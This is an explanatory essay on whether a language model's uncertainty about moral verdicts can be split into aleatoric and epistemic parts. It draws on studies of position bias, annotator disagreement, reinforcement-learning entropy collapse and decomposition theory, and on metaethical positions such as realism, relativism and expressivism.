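Researchers can remove much of this doubt by asking every question twice, with the outcomes swapped the second time. *Do large language models rank moral values?* (2026) calls this standard practice and does it for every pair of moral wrongs it compares. *Training-Free Cultural Alignment of Large Language Models via Persona Disagreement* (2026) applies it to Moral Machine scenarios. It takes half the difference between the logit gaps in the two orders, which cancels any constant bias towards a position. For the imaginary model before dropout, this gives a preference for the younger group of (4.60 − 0)/2 = 2.30. Half the sum of the gaps gives the bias towards "Case 1", which is also 2.30.

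The averaging corrects the reported decision but leaves the model itself as biased as before, as the cultural alignment study points out. It also corrects only for position bias. *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment* (2026) separates a model's moral stance from its position, word and verdict biases.

A researcher who tested both orders could divide the uncertainty into three parts instead of two: dependence on the characters, dependence on the order once the characters are known, and the remainder. Kwon and colleagues' models are open, so anyone with the hardware could run this test, with and without dropout.

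Another 2026 study, *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models*, has the kind of data that a split requires but does not compute one. It uses 2,939 personal conflicts from an online forum where people ask whether they were in the wrong. It measures the entropy of repeated verdicts on the same text, then changes the text and counts how often the verdict flips. The entropy resembles a within-run term. The flip count depends on the differences between versions, but it is not a mutual information, so the two measures don't add up to a total.

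### Human disagreement about moral values in text

Skorski and Landowska apply the terms "aleatoric" and "epistemic" to a different moral task, in which models identify the moral values a text expresses, such as care, fairness or loyalty. For example, "Respect your elders and follow traditional values that built this nation" expresses authority. A model can do this well without judging whether people should respect their elders.

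They used three collections of texts that people had already labelled.

| Source of texts | Texts | Annotators | Labels per text, on average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Twitter | 33,686 | 23 | 3.8 |
| News | 54,867 | 654 | 1.3 |
| Reddit | 17,885 | 6 | 3.4 |

The annotators often disagreed, so Skorski and Landowska estimated the correct labels with a version of the Dawid–Skene model. It assumes that each text has one true label and that each annotator has fixed error rates. The probability that text i has true label k, given the labels y that the annotators assigned, is

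P(zᵢ = k) ∝ πₖ × Πⱼ θⱼ(yᵢⱼ | k)

Here πₖ is how common label k is overall, and θⱼ(y | k) is the probability that annotator j writes y when the true label is k. Suppose a value is present in half of all texts and every annotator is right 80% of the time. If two annotators mark it present and one marks it absent, the probability that it is present is 80%.

Skorski and Landowska equate aleatoric uncertainty with human disagreement, but the formula treats disagreement as annotator error. If the annotators' error rates are 20% each and seven out of ten mark the value as present, the probability that it is present rises to 99.6%. With 70 out of 100, the annotators are just as divided, but almost no uncertainty about the true label remains. Uncertainty that more labels can remove is epistemic on the usual definition. The formula reflects the disagreement only in the annotators' error rates.

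The study uses "epistemic" to mean the model's sensitivity across domains and moral values, which appears in the results as differences in accuracy between the three collections and the five values. It reports no separate figure for either kind of uncertainty and computes accuracy from single best estimates of the error rates, so it does not split the uncertainty of any model's answer.

The paper's results concern accuracy. The researchers added Claude Sonnet 4, DeepSeek-V3 and Llama 4 Maverick as extra annotators, one at a time, and estimated their error rates the same way as people's. The models typically ranked in the top quarter of annotators. On average, they missed a value in 19.4% of the cases where it was present, compared with 52.7% for people. They also wrongly reported a value in 16.1% of the cases where it was absent, compared with 10.1% for people.

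These comparisons depend on the estimated truth, which the model's own labels help to determine. Those labels probably have the most influence on the news texts, since at least two-thirds of them have only one human label. If the person and the model disagree about such a text, the estimate gives more weight to whichever seems more reliable on other texts. Skorski and Landowska also had an independent expert review texts where the models had found far more moral content than people had, and the expert agreed with the models in most cases. This supports their view that annotators overlook moral language, at least in the texts selected for review.

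*Decomposing LLM-Judge Uncertainty to Target Expert Labels* (2026) computes both parts for language models that grade items in place of human experts, though not for moral questions. The target is the distribution of labels that a pool of experts would give, so an item need not have one true label. The aleatoric part is the spread of that distribution, and the epistemic part is the model's uncertainty about where the distribution lies. A small regression, fitted to labels that experts have already provided, estimates how reliable the model's prediction is for each item. Both parts can then be calculated with simple formulas, without querying the model again.

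The study first tests the method on dice, where the true bias and the amount of disagreement in the pool are both known. It then applies the method to ChaosNLI, a collection of sentence pairs that people interpret differently, and uses the epistemic part to choose which pairs most need more human labels. This worked better than choosing by total uncertainty, but no better than a simple rule based on counts.

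## Which assumptions does the split rest on?

The names "aleatoric" and "epistemic" fit the two terms only under four assumptions:

- There is a target distribution, meaning the distribution of answers that a perfect predictor would give.
- The model would reach that distribution with enough data.
- The runs represent what the model does not know.
- Epistemic uncertainty is the part that more data removes.

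All four assumptions are plausible for a coin of unknown bias, where the bias is the target and each toss gives evidence about it. Each is harder to defend for a language model that answers a moral question.

### The target changes after pretraining

During pretraining, the model's target is the distribution of human text. A perfect predictor would give each possible next word the probability with which writers use it in that context. If a sentence begins "Helping a dying parent to end her life is", the target probability of "wrong" is how often people continue with that word. This distribution describes what people write rather than what is right, but it exists, and more text brings the model closer to it.

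Post-training replaces this target. Dierking, Shapira and Boehmer (2026), in *What Is Lost in Post-Training*, set out what its usual steps aim for. Fine-tuning on one chosen answer works best, by its own measure, when the model gives that answer with probability 1, however divided people are. Reinforcement learning maximizes the average reward minus a penalty for departing from the base model. The ideal result is

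P(y) ∝ P_base(y) × exp(β × r(y))

Here r(y) is the reward for answer y, and a larger β means a weaker penalty.

Suppose the base model is equally likely to call assisted suicide permissible or impermissible, and 55% of the people who supply the preference data favor "permissible". Under the usual model of preferences, the gap in reward between the two answers is ln(55/45), or about 0.2. The trained model then answers "permissible" 55% of the time with β = 1, 88% with β = 10, and 98% with β = 20. The entropy of its answers falls from 0.993 bits to 0.525 and then to 0.129, even though the preference data are the same in all three cases.

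Other work on reinforcement learning also traces the fall in entropy to the reward. *What Broke & Why* (2026) describes a feedback loop in which training raises the probability of successful replies, the model tries fewer alternatives, and training reinforces an even narrower set. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) attributes the narrowing to the goal of maximizing expected reward. In *Learning Dynamics in RL Post-Training for Language Models* (2026), the entropy of the first token fell steadily during training and ended much lower for a group of high-reward training samples than for a low-reward group.

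A model can even lose knowledge as its choices become firmer. Dierking and colleagues used questions about everyday decisions with two possible actions, each expressing one side of a cultural difference such as individualism versus collectivism. They trained three models towards one side at a time. With fine-tuning, the models soon chose the trained side on nearly all new questions, including those on topics left out of the training. As training continued, the models also became worse at recognizing which answer expressed the opposing view. The training was deliberately one-sided, whereas developers normally combine many goals, so deployed models may lose less knowledge.

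The fall in entropy also depends on the context in which the model is writing. *From Simulation to Enaction* (2026) reports that the median entropy per token of Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct was about 0.03 bits on its own chat replies and 2.5 bits on web text. Part of this gap arises because a model's own replies consist mostly of tokens it considered likely. But five chat models also had lower entropy in the assistant's turn than in the user's. The same model might therefore put most of its probability on one moral verdict when replying as an assistant, but spread it more evenly across several when continuing a web page.

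### A larger model as a stand-in for the target

Nobody can observe the target distribution of human text directly, so Ahdritz, Qin and colleagues (2024) used a larger model in its place in *Distinguishing the Knowable from the Unknowable with Language Models*. When a small model was uncertain about the next token, they called its uncertainty epistemic if the larger model was nearly certain, and "aleatoric-like" if the larger model was uncertain too. For example, a larger model should be able to predict the next word after "Vänern is the largest lake in", but any model should be uncertain after "Vänern is", which has many natural continuations.

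Ahdritz and colleagues trained a simple classifier to predict these labels from the small model's internal activations. With LLaMA models of 7 and 65 billion weights, the classifier had an AUROC of 0.93 on new Wikipedia articles and between 0.79 and 0.88 on computer code, parliamentary debates and question-and-answer forums. The small model's entropy alone gave 0.54. These tests left out tokens on which the larger model was only moderately uncertain, and the classifier's accuracy fell from the high eighties to about 75% when the researchers included them. Their test of a form of self-conditioning that needs no classifier gave an AUROC of 0.68 with the same two models but was near chance with another family, Pythia.

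The method relies on scaling laws, the regular improvement in next-token prediction as models grow. These laws give some reason to expect a larger model to be closer to the target, but Ahdritz and colleagues point out two sources of error. The "aleatoric-like" group includes facts that neither model has learned. And if the larger model has memorized a passage, it will predict even an arbitrary word in it with certainty, so the method will count the small model's uncertainty about that word as epistemic.

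Scaling laws describe how well models predict text, not how well they judge moral questions, and post-training could affect a moral verdict much as memorization does. Suppose a small model is evenly split on assisted suicide. One company has trained its large model to answer "permissible" firmly, and another has trained its own to answer "impermissible" just as firmly. Whichever large model the researcher uses, the small model's uncertainty counts as epistemic, because the method considers only how confident the larger model is. The two clusters of models in Scherrer and colleagues' survey give some reason to expect such conflicts. A large model without post-training would avoid this problem, but it would still be a proxy for what people write.

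### What would remain after unlimited data?

Bickford Smith and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty*, define irreducible uncertainty as what would remain if the model learned from unlimited data. The within-run term is only an estimate of this. For the coin of unknown bias, the estimate before any toss is 0.721 bits, an average over all the biases the coin might have. This can be far from the entropy that would remain after unlimited tosses, which is 1 bit for a fair coin, 0.469 bits for one that lands heads 90% of the time, and 0 for one with two heads.

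The between-run term is also an estimate of how much the entropy would fall. Bickford Smith and colleagues tested it in simple simulations where the model was guaranteed to learn the true distribution eventually. The estimate was poor after a few observations and improved with more. They also cite earlier experiments with little training data, whose results suggest that treating all of the uncertainty as reducible would have been more accurate. In their simulations, the between-run term was a better estimate of how much one more observation would reveal about the model's parameters. This may be why it helps researchers choose which examples to label next.

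Researchers often confuse the entropy that would remain after unlimited data with the spread in the data used to train or evaluate a model. Suppose 60% of the relevant texts in a model's training data call assisted suicide permissible, an entropy of 0.971 bits, and 80% of survey respondents do, an entropy of 0.722 bits. The model's within-run term might be 0.469 bits, and the entropy left after unlimited data might differ from all three. Researchers call all four quantities "aleatoric", but they can measure only the first three.

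Bickford Smith and colleagues show that unlimited data defines the split only if one also specifies how the model learns, how it gathers data, and how mistakes are penalized. The penalty determines the right measure of spread. Entropy follows from one standard penalty for probability forecasts (minus the logarithm of the probability given to the true answer), and variance follows from squared error. If the model must choose a verdict and every wrong choice is equally bad, its uncertainty is the probability of choosing wrongly. In the ensemble at 0.9, 0.9, 0.1 and 0.1, this probability is 50% for someone who doesn't know the run and 10% for someone who does, so 80% of the uncertainty is epistemic, compared with 53% using entropy and 64% using variance. Choosing between these measures for a moral verdict requires first deciding what counts as a mistake and how bad it is.

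The split depends on how the model learns, because some models could never reach the target. A model that can represent only straight-line relationships will keep making errors on a curved one, however much data it gets. As ICLR Blogposts explains, some researchers call this remaining error aleatoric because no data would remove it from that model, and others call it epistemic because a better model would remove it. The same essay describes a similar problem with chatbots. If a chatbot hasn't been told whether a user's partner consented to having their messages read, it can ask. Its uncertainty is epistemic while it can still ask questions, and aleatoric once it has to answer.

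### Uncertainty that more of the same data cannot remove

Young (2026) proves in *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind* that the usual measure of epistemic uncertainty can contradict its usual definition. His example is equivalent to a machine with two buttons. The left button tosses a fair coin each time. The right button always shows the same side, chosen by one fair toss when the machine was built. All the training data come from the left button, and the task is to predict what the right button will show.

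Two hypotheses about the right button, "always heads" and "always tails", are equally likely, so total uncertainty about its result is 1 bit. Either hypothesis makes the result certain, so the within-run term is zero and the whole bit is epistemic. One press of the right button would remove it, but pressing the left button gives no information about the right one, so the bit remains however much left-button data the learner collects.

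The example shows that epistemic uncertainty can't always be both the mutual information and the part that disappears with more training data. By the first definition the whole bit is epistemic. By the second none of it is, and it would have to be aleatoric, although the within-run term is zero. Young therefore divides uncertainty into three parts: aleatoric, epistemic that more of the same data would reduce, and epistemic that only another kind of data would reduce. (In ethics, more text of the kind a model has already read might be the left button.)

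A defender of the split could reply that "reducible" means reducible by some data, not necessarily by more data of the same kind. Young accepts that most researchers would say this if asked, but argues that their methods assume otherwise. For example, some systems respond to high epistemic uncertainty by collecting more data from the usual source, and some researchers validate an estimate of this uncertainty by showing that it shrinks as the dataset grows.

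The difficulty can arise even when useful data are just rare. If one in a million presses is of the right button, a learner that sees 100,000 presses has about a 90% chance of never seeing a useful one, and the expected epistemic uncertainty is still 0.905 bits.

New data can even create epistemic uncertainty. Suppose someone tosses two fair coins out of sight, and the task is to predict the second, with the first coin's result as the hypothesis. At the start, knowing the first coin would not help, so the one bit of uncertainty about the second is all aleatoric. Then someone reveals that the two coins match. The second coin is still just as hard to predict, but knowing the first would now reveal it, so the bit has become epistemic.

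### Do the runs show what the model does not know?

If the right button showed its fixed side only 90% of the time, the ensemble at 0.9, 0.9, 0.1 and 0.1 would measure the uncertainty correctly, with 0.469 bits aleatoric and 0.531 bits epistemic.

Ordinary training doesn't produce such an ensemble. Young considers networks that learn from many machines, each with its own hidden setting. The best forecast for a new machine is 50%, so every well-trained network gives that forecast. The between-run term therefore falls to zero, although the epistemic uncertainty is still 0.531 bits. In Young's experiment with ensembles of eight small networks, this term fell from 0.333 bits early in training to 0.0005 bits at the end.

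Something similar could happen with language models, which learn from documents by many writers in many circumstances. A model may split evenly on a moral question because it can't choose between firm verdicts, and separately trained copies might all split the same way. Self-conditioning could in principle reveal this if researchers trained the model on pairs of answers, as Johnson and colleagues did.

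Ensembles can also disagree too much. Young analyses linear models with more weights than data points, where many settings of the weights fit the data perfectly and the one a model reaches depends on its random starting weights. Doubling the scale of these starting weights quadruples the variance between runs, although the data and the true epistemic uncertainty stay the same. Simulated ensembles matched Young's formula with a median error of 1.9%. Members of an adapter ensemble also differ because of random starting values, so the researcher's choice of scale may affect their disagreement too, though Young's proof covers only linear models.

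### Do the two measures behave as they should?

Even if the runs represented the model's ignorance perfectly, the entropy terms might not measure it well. *Quantifying Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (Wimmer, Sale and colleagues, 2022) lists properties that such measures should have and shows that the usual measures lack several.

Epistemic uncertainty should be highest when the learner knows nothing. Someone who considers every bias of a coin equally likely is close to that state, but their between-run term is only 0.279 bits. It reaches 1 bit only if they have ruled out everything except "always heads" and "always tails", which requires knowing a good deal about the coin. Wimmer and colleagues conclude that the between-run term measures conflict between hypotheses more than ignorance.

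Researchers who define epistemic uncertainty as disagreement don't consider this a fault. They expect two contradictory hypotheses to get the highest score, according to an ICLR Blogposts essay that treats both views as equally well grounded. The choice between these views matters to a developer who wants to find the dilemmas on which a model has no view. Ranking by the between-run term would put a dilemma on which the model's runs give firm but contradictory answers ahead of one on which every probability seems equally plausible.

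The between-run term also depends on where the plausible probabilities lie. If a coin's chance of heads could be anything from 0.3 to 0.7, the term is 0.039 bits. If it could be anything from 0.6 to 1, an equally wide range, the term is 0.068 bits.

Wimmer and colleagues also question whether the two parts should add up to the total. At the start of learning, both total and epistemic uncertainty should be at their maximum. If that maximum is 1 bit for each, subtracting epistemic from total uncertainty leaves an aleatoric part of zero, even when the coin is fair. They suggest the difference is at best a lower bound on the true aleatoric uncertainty.

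Their experiments with image classifiers support the same conclusion. As they increased the training data from 1% to 100% of the available images, the aleatoric estimate fell in three of four cases, although the images were no less noisy. Much of the estimated aleatoric uncertainty therefore probably came from a lack of training data. Reducing the images to a few pixels usually raised the aleatoric estimate but left the epistemic one very low, even when accuracy fell sharply.

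In practice, the two estimates often rise and fall together. A study by Mucsányi and colleagues, cited in ICLR Blogposts, tested twelve methods and found rank correlations of 0.8 to 0.999 between the two. The aleatoric and epistemic estimates were about equally good at detecting unfamiliar inputs, and also at predicting disagreement among human annotators.

### Questions with several right answers

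Most tests of uncertainty methods for language models use questions with one right answer, so any spread in the answers comes from the model's lack of knowledge, and total uncertainty is enough to detect it. *MAQA* (Yang, Yoo and Lee, 2024) contains 2,042 questions that each have several right answers, such as which countries belong to the Commonwealth. The methods tested were generally worse at telling right answers from wrong ones on these questions than on single-answer questions, although entropy and the consistency of repeated answers still helped somewhat. With Qwen1.5-7b, the AUROC for entropy was 0.69 on single-answer questions and 0.61 on multi-answer questions.

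Tomov, Fuchsgruber and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Certainty*, found a larger drop, to nearly random performance on ambiguous questions. Their datasets include the true distribution of answers to each question, which moral dilemmas lack.

*Why Don't You Know* (2026) compares three versions of the same question, in 539 sets, so that subject matter doesn't differ between them. One version has a single right answer, one (such as "Name one of the two main factions in the English Civil War") accepts any of several answers, and one leaves out so much that the model should ask for clarification. The researchers tested 16 methods on five models and scored how well each method picked out bad answers, with 0 for random choice and 1 for a perfect ranking. Semantic entropy, which groups answers by meaning before computing their entropy, scored 0.589 on the single-answer questions, 0.429 on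 those with several valid answers, and 0.444 on a mixture of single-answer and unclear questions. Averaged across the models, all the other methods also scored lower in the last two settings than on single-answer questions alone.

Uncertainty scores rise when a question has several valid answers. A model that knows four equally good answers to a question may give each a probability of 25%. The entropy is then 2 bits, the same as for a model that is guessing between four answers of which only one is right. Unclear questions have the opposite effect. The models almost never asked for clarification but settled on one reading and answered it consistently, so their uncertainty scores were lower than for questions they got wrong.

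A moral dilemma can combine the two problems. Both options may be acceptable, which spreads out the verdicts, and the description may omit a decisive fact, which the model fills in without any indication in its answer. The errors could partly cancel, leaving a moderate total that hides both. The study covers only factual questions in English. Its main tests did not include reasoning models, although a smaller test with GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.6 found the same decline.

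The researchers checked each reply against a list of correct answers. If the reply was correct, they attributed the model's uncertainty to having several valid answers to choose from, and if it was wrong, to a lack of knowledge. This check works for a moral question only if people agree on which verdicts are correct.

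## What would each part mean if there is no agreed moral truth?

A verdict such as "permissible" can tell us what people would say about an act or whether the act is right. These two questions are easy to keep apart when the subject is factual. If 70% of people believe that Sydney is the capital of Australia, a model that predicts their answers should give "Sydney" a probability of 70%, while a model that names the capital should give it 0%. The two questions are easier to confuse in ethics because researchers usually have only people's answers to check a model against.

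### Predicting what people would say

Suppose 70% of the adults in a country would call it permissible for the grown child to help the dying mother end her life. The best forecast is then a 70% probability that a randomly chosen adult would call it permissible, which has an entropy of 0.881 bits. This uncertainty is aleatoric, because a forecaster who knew the exact share would still have it. The model's uncertainty about the share itself is epistemic, and a larger survey would reduce it. Both statements hold whether or not there is a moral truth, because the forecast is only about what people would answer.

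The size of the aleatoric part depends on what the forecaster knows about the respondent. *JUCAL* (2026), which presents a method for calibrating both kinds of uncertainty, points out that measuring additional features can reduce aleatoric uncertainty. Suppose half of the adults are religious, and 45% of the religious adults would answer "permissible", compared with 95% of the others. Knowing whether the respondent is religious reduces the forecaster's average aleatoric uncertainty from 0.881 bits to 0.640, even though the disagreement in the population stays the same.

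Skorski and Landowska seem to have this first question in mind when they call human disagreement aleatoric, because disagreement among people is part of the answer only if the task is to predict people's judgments.

### Judging what is right

Whether an act is right is harder to check. Alizadeh, Gilardi and Samei (2026), in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Moral Values from Language Models*, acknowledge that competing moral frameworks and widespread biases make it difficult to build an answer key. They still measure success by agreement with the labels in existing moral benchmarks. A high score shows that a model reproduces those labels, but it shows correct moral judgment only if the labels are correct.

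Suppose the facts of the assisted-suicide case are settled: the mother has weeks to live, no treatment relieves her pain, she is of sound mind and has asked repeatedly, the law allows it, and the rest of the family agrees. Someone can know all this and still not know whether it is morally permissible for the child to help. In *Moral Uncertainty*, MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord (2020) use the title term for this kind of doubt. One of their examples is Alice, who knows exactly what £20 would do if she spent it on malaria nets, but not whether she is obliged to give it away instead of eating out.

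Suppose four runs of a model assign probabilities of 0.9, 0.9, 0.1 and 0.1 to "permissible". The within-run term is again 0.469 bits, and the between-run term is 0.531 bits. The meaning of these figures depends on what a perfect judge would answer, and philosophers disagree about that.

| View of ethics | What a perfect judge would answer | What a model might not know |
|---|---|---|
| There is one moral truth | The true verdict, with certainty | The truth |
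| Moral truth is relative to a standard | The verdict of the standard that the question refers to | Which standard that is, or what it implies |
| Moral claims express attitudes | Depends on what moral certainty is | Depends on what moral certainty is |
| Some questions have no determinate answer | Neither verdict, in those cases | That the case is one of them |
| A fair procedure settles the matter | The outcome of the procedure | How the procedure would turn out |

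### One moral truth

If there is one moral truth, the perfect judge has no uncertainty about a fully described case, so the aleatoric part is zero and the model's entire one bit of uncertainty is epistemic. The formula still puts 0.469 bits in the within-run term, which researchers would normally call aleatoric. But on this view those bits measure each run's uncertainty about a fixed answer, like that of a pupil who is 90% sure of the answer to a sum.

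Collecting more human verdicts may never remove this uncertainty. If people would split 70 to 30 whether or not the act is permissible, learning how they split gives the model no information about the truth. This would be a moral version of Young's example, where only a different kind of data helps. Philosophers don't agree on what such data would be in ethics, or whether anyone could collect them.

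Some researchers would still call such uncertainty aleatoric. *Position* (2025), a paper on uncertainty in language-model agents, describes a school of thought that applies the label to any uncertainty the best model of a chosen type would still have. A moral realist who thought no model trained on human verdicts could reach the truth might therefore accept an aleatoric part in this sense. But it would describe a limit of those models, and the realist could still hold that the dilemma has a right answer.

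### Truth relative to a standard

If relativists are right that an act is permissible or impermissible only relative to a standard, such as a culture's, even the fully described case is incomplete without one. Suppose the two runs at 0.9 apply a secular medical association's standard and the two at 0.1 apply a church's. The 0.531 bits between the runs then arise because the question doesn't specify a standard, and specifying one in the prompt removes them. Similarly, the extra feature in *JUCAL* reduces aleatoric uncertainty by changing the problem.

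If each standard gives a definite verdict on the case, the remaining 0.469 bits are epistemic, because studying the standard more closely would remove them. This reverses the usual labels, as the clarification method also does.

Relativism also affects how survey results should be interpreted. Robinson (2023), in *Moral disagreement and artificial intelligence*, considers a version in which morality depends on a culture's practices. Two members of one culture can then disagree about a moral fact, but two people from different cultures who give opposite answers may both be right about what is moral for them. A survey within one culture could help a model learn that culture's standard. An international survey would combine answers about different standards, so a 70 to 30 split might not reflect any disagreement.

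### Moral claims as expressions of attitude

Non-cognitivists hold that a moral judgment is a desire-like attitude rather than a belief. On this view, someone who calls assisted suicide wrong is expressing disapproval of it, not describing a fact. Non-cognitivists have to explain what it means to be more or less certain of such a judgment before anyone can split moral uncertainty into parts.

Michael Smith raised this problem in 2002, and Bykvist and Olson have since argued against several attempted solutions. A person can be certain that a white lie is slightly wrong and only half convinced that eating meat is gravely wrong. These judgments differ in both certainty and the importance they give to the wrong. If moral judgments are beliefs, they can differ in both ways, because how strongly someone believes an act is wrong can vary separately from how wrong they believe it is. But a desire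 seems to have only one strength at any time. If moral judgments are desires, that strength could represent certainty or importance, but not both.

How firmly a desire resists new information can't tell us how certain someone is of a moral view. MacAskill and colleagues describe someone who is certain of each strong moral opinion while she holds it, but whose opinions change depending on which newspaper she reads.

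James Lenman's reply adds a belief to the desire. On his account, someone who wonders whether an act is wrong is wondering whether an improved version of themselves, perhaps cleverer and fully informed, would disapprove of it. This belief can come in degrees. The objection is that it concerns a matter of fact. A person could be sure what the improved self would say and still have a moral doubt about whether that self was right.

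Michael Ridge tried to include that doubt by making certainty also depend on how strongly the person wants to follow such an adviser, relative to their other desires. But then falling in love would make people less certain that murder is wrong, because their other desires would grow stronger. Using the absolute strength of the desire avoids this result, but then depression would reduce moral certainty, because it weakens desires in general.

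In *Normative uncertainty for non-cognitivists*, Sepielli (2012) explains moral uncertainty using two attitudes, being in favour of blaming an act and the blame itself. The strength of the first gives the certainty of a moral judgment and the strength of the second gives the importance of the wrong, so the two can vary separately. Being certain that tax evasion is a minor wrong means being strongly in favour of blaming it weakly, while suspecting that eating factory-farmed chicken is a major wrong means being weakly in favour of blaming it strongly. MacAskill and colleagues object that a utilitarian may be certain that murder is wrong without being in favour of blaming it, if blame does more harm than good. They also doubt that the strength of such an attitude can be compared with the strength of a belief, although people are plainly more certain that 2 + 2 = 4 than that utilitarianism is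 true.

*Attitudinal Ambivalence* (Makins, 2021) offers a simpler reply, that moral doubt is a conflict between attitudes. Its example is a student of Jean-Paul Sartre's who had to choose during the war between joining the Free French and staying with his mother. He knew what he wanted, but he wanted two incompatible things. Ambivalence differs from importance, and it increases as the conflicting reasons become stronger and more evenly balanced. A critic could answer that a person may have conflicting desires and still be certain what is right.

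Bykvist and Olson (2017), in *Non-Cognitivism and Fundamental Moral Certitude*, reject two further proposals, by John Eriksson and Ragnar Francén Olinder. Other expressivists define certainty by what a person would risk on a judgment, which might let them use the same account for moral and factual beliefs. Bykvist, Björkholm and Olson (2020), in *Quasi-realism and normative certitude*, still call the challenge difficult. MacAskill and colleagues concede that they have not shown that it is impossible to meet.

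The choice between these replies changes what the aleatoric-epistemic split would measure. On Lenman's account, a perfect judge would know what the improved self approves of, so all of a model's uncertainty is epistemic if that self has a definite attitude to the case. On Makins's account, an even split between options can express a conflict that no further information would resolve, so it need not be epistemic. It also isn't aleatoric like uncertainty about a coin toss, because Sartre's student was not waiting for an outcome.

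Verdict distributions also can't represent everything in Makins's account. Since the 1970s, some psychologists have measured positive and negative attitudes to a thing on separate scales, because a single scale can't distinguish people who feel strongly both ways from people who hardly care. A distribution over "permissible" and "impermissible" is a single scale, so a probability of 50% could mean strong reasons on both sides or none on either, and each entropy term would be the same in both cases.

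### Questions with no determinate answer

Some moral questions may have no determinate answer. Gamester notes in *Expressivism and Moral Vagueness* that some actions are clearly permissible and others clearly impermissible, with borderline cases in between. Suppose the mother had a year to live instead of weeks, or three years, or ten. There may be no exact point at which helping her stops being permissible.

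In a borderline case, an even split might be the right final state for a model, and more training should not change it. The model's uncertainty would then fit the definition of aleatoric uncertainty as what a better-informed model would still have. But it differs from uncertainty about a coin toss, because the frequency of heads makes one forecast better than another, and nothing similar makes 50% a better answer than 40% in a borderline case. Entropy is based on a penalty that depends on the true answer, and here there is none. The uncertainty isn't epistemic either, unless vague words have sharp boundaries that nobody can locate, as some philosophers think.

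If the researcher allowed "no determinate answer" as a third option, a model that identified a case as borderline could give that option probability 1 instead of splitting its probability evenly between the other two. Its entropy would then be zero.

Incomparable options cause a different problem. On some of the views that MacAskill and colleagues discuss, a career as a clarinettist is neither better nor worse than one as a philosopher, and the two are not equally good. If they were equally good, a slightly higher salary would make the clarinettist's career better, but if they are incomparable, it may not. An even split would misdescribe the comparison because it suggests a tie.

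Incomparability can make a moral verdict certain. MacAskill and colleagues generally count an option as permissible if no alternative is better. If helping the mother and refusing are incomparable, neither is better, so both are permissible. The correct answer to "May the child help?" is then "yes", with zero entropy, but "Which should the child do?" has no correct answer. A researcher who treated the two prompts as paraphrases would expect the same uncertainty from both.

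An ensemble could not easily represent incomparability either. When a theory leaves some options incomparable, MacAskill and colleagues consider every numerical ranking that fits what the theory does imply, and they rank one option above another only if it is higher in all of them. They don't assign probabilities to these rankings, so a researcher who used them as runs would have to invent weights, and the between-run term would depend on those weights.

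### A fair procedure

Some moral disagreements may call for a decision everyone can accept. Robinson compares two kinds of ordinary disagreement. If Alice thinks the cinema is open and Bob thinks it is closed, their opinions are evidence about a fact. If Carla wants to ski on holiday and Dan wants to snorkel, there is no fact about which is better, and someone planning their trip should look for a fair compromise.

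Robinson's conference abstract, *Moral Disagreement and Artificial Intelligence* (2021), contrasts "political solutions" to moral disagreement, which aim at a fair compromise, with "epistemic solutions", which aim at moral truth. The longer paper calls the first kind compromise solutions and adds a third kind, which applies a moral theory or principle and largely ignores who disagrees with whom.

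When a procedure settles the matter, it takes people's disagreement as an input and determines how much uncertainty is aleatoric. Suppose again that 70% of people would permit the act. A majority vote then gives "permissible" with certainty, so the aleatoric part is zero. If officials instead draw one ballot at random, the result is "permissible" with a probability of 70%, and the 0.881 bits are literally aleatoric, like the uncertainty in a throw of dice. A procedure that works out what people would choose if they didn't know their own beliefs or place in society could give a result that doesn't depend on the 70% at all, which is why Robinson classes it as a moral solution.

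The epistemic part is the model's uncertainty about the outcome. If the model estimates support at 55%, with a standard error of 5 percentage points, it should assign a probability of about 84% to a majority vote permitting the act. That leaves 0.63 bits of uncertainty, which a large enough survey would remove. People can therefore be almost evenly divided on a question that has no aleatoric part.

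### Is disagreement evidence about moral truth?

If there is a moral truth, learning more human verdicts can reduce a model's uncertainty about it only if those verdicts are evidence of it. One argument that they are is that many fallible judges can be reliable together. If each person is right 60% of the time, independently of the others, the majority of 101 people is right about 98% of the time. Robinson mentions this idea, the "wisdom of the crowd", as a reason to expect better moral decisions from many people than from any single decision-maker.

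Robinson also gives the main reason for doubt, which is that if finding the correct moral theory is like finding the correct physical theory, a popular vote would produce a "folk morality" as inaccurate as folk physics. Most people would make the same mistakes, so their errors would not cancel out. If each person were right only 40% of the time, a majority of 101 people would be wrong about 98% of the time.

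A survey of 100 people, 70 of whom answer "permissible", shows how much depends on the assumption. Suppose a model starts out evenly split.

- If each person is right 60% of the time, independently of the others, the odds in favour of "permissible" rise to about 11 million to one.
- If everyone follows the prevailing view in their culture, and such views are right 80% of the time, the probability is 80%. This leaves 0.722 bits of uncertainty, however many more members of that culture the model hears from.
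- If people would divide the same way whatever the truth, the probability stays at 50%.

None of these assumptions leads to a probability of 70%. The share of people who accept a verdict is generally not the probability that the verdict is correct, so a model that matches the human share has estimated how many people accept the verdict, not how likely the verdict is to be correct.

Researchers can't easily find out which assumption holds. They can measure how often people are right about capital cities by comparing their answers with an atlas. Robinson points out that everyone can agree on what good evidence looks like in simple factual disputes, but often can't in moral disputes. People may be less sure how to gather and use moral evidence than about the moral questions themselves.

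The same disagreement may also give one judge a reason to be less confident but not another. Some philosophers think people need not lose confidence in their moral beliefs when someone disagrees with them. Robinson notes that an AI system might still have to lose confidence, if people have more direct access to moral truth and the system can learn about it only through them.

A system can use disagreement in both ways at once. In Robinson's example, some people think a law requiring seat belts would save lives, and others think it would violate freedom. A system might be unsure whether the law is right but sure that a vote is the right way to decide. If people also disagree about whether to vote, the system needs a rule for handling that disagreement, and it has to choose a starting point. Robinson proposes choosing the one with the least moral risk, which depends on the chance of going wrong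 and how bad that would be. This proposal favours neither epistemic nor compromise solutions in general.

### Labels without a single truth

People who build datasets face a version of this problem whenever annotators disagree. *The Perspectivist Paradigm Shift* (Fleisig, Blodgett and colleagues, 2024) describes the traditional approach as treating annotators as noisy instruments and combining their labels, often by majority vote, to recover one true label. "Perspectivist" researchers instead treat the disagreement as information worth keeping.

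Fleisig and colleagues argue that there is often no single true label. The task may be underspecified, as when annotators don't know whether a picture of a bird counts as a "bird", or reasonable people who fully understand the task may disagree. An annotator far from the average may even be the best informed, for example if they are the only one who belongs to the community the text is about.

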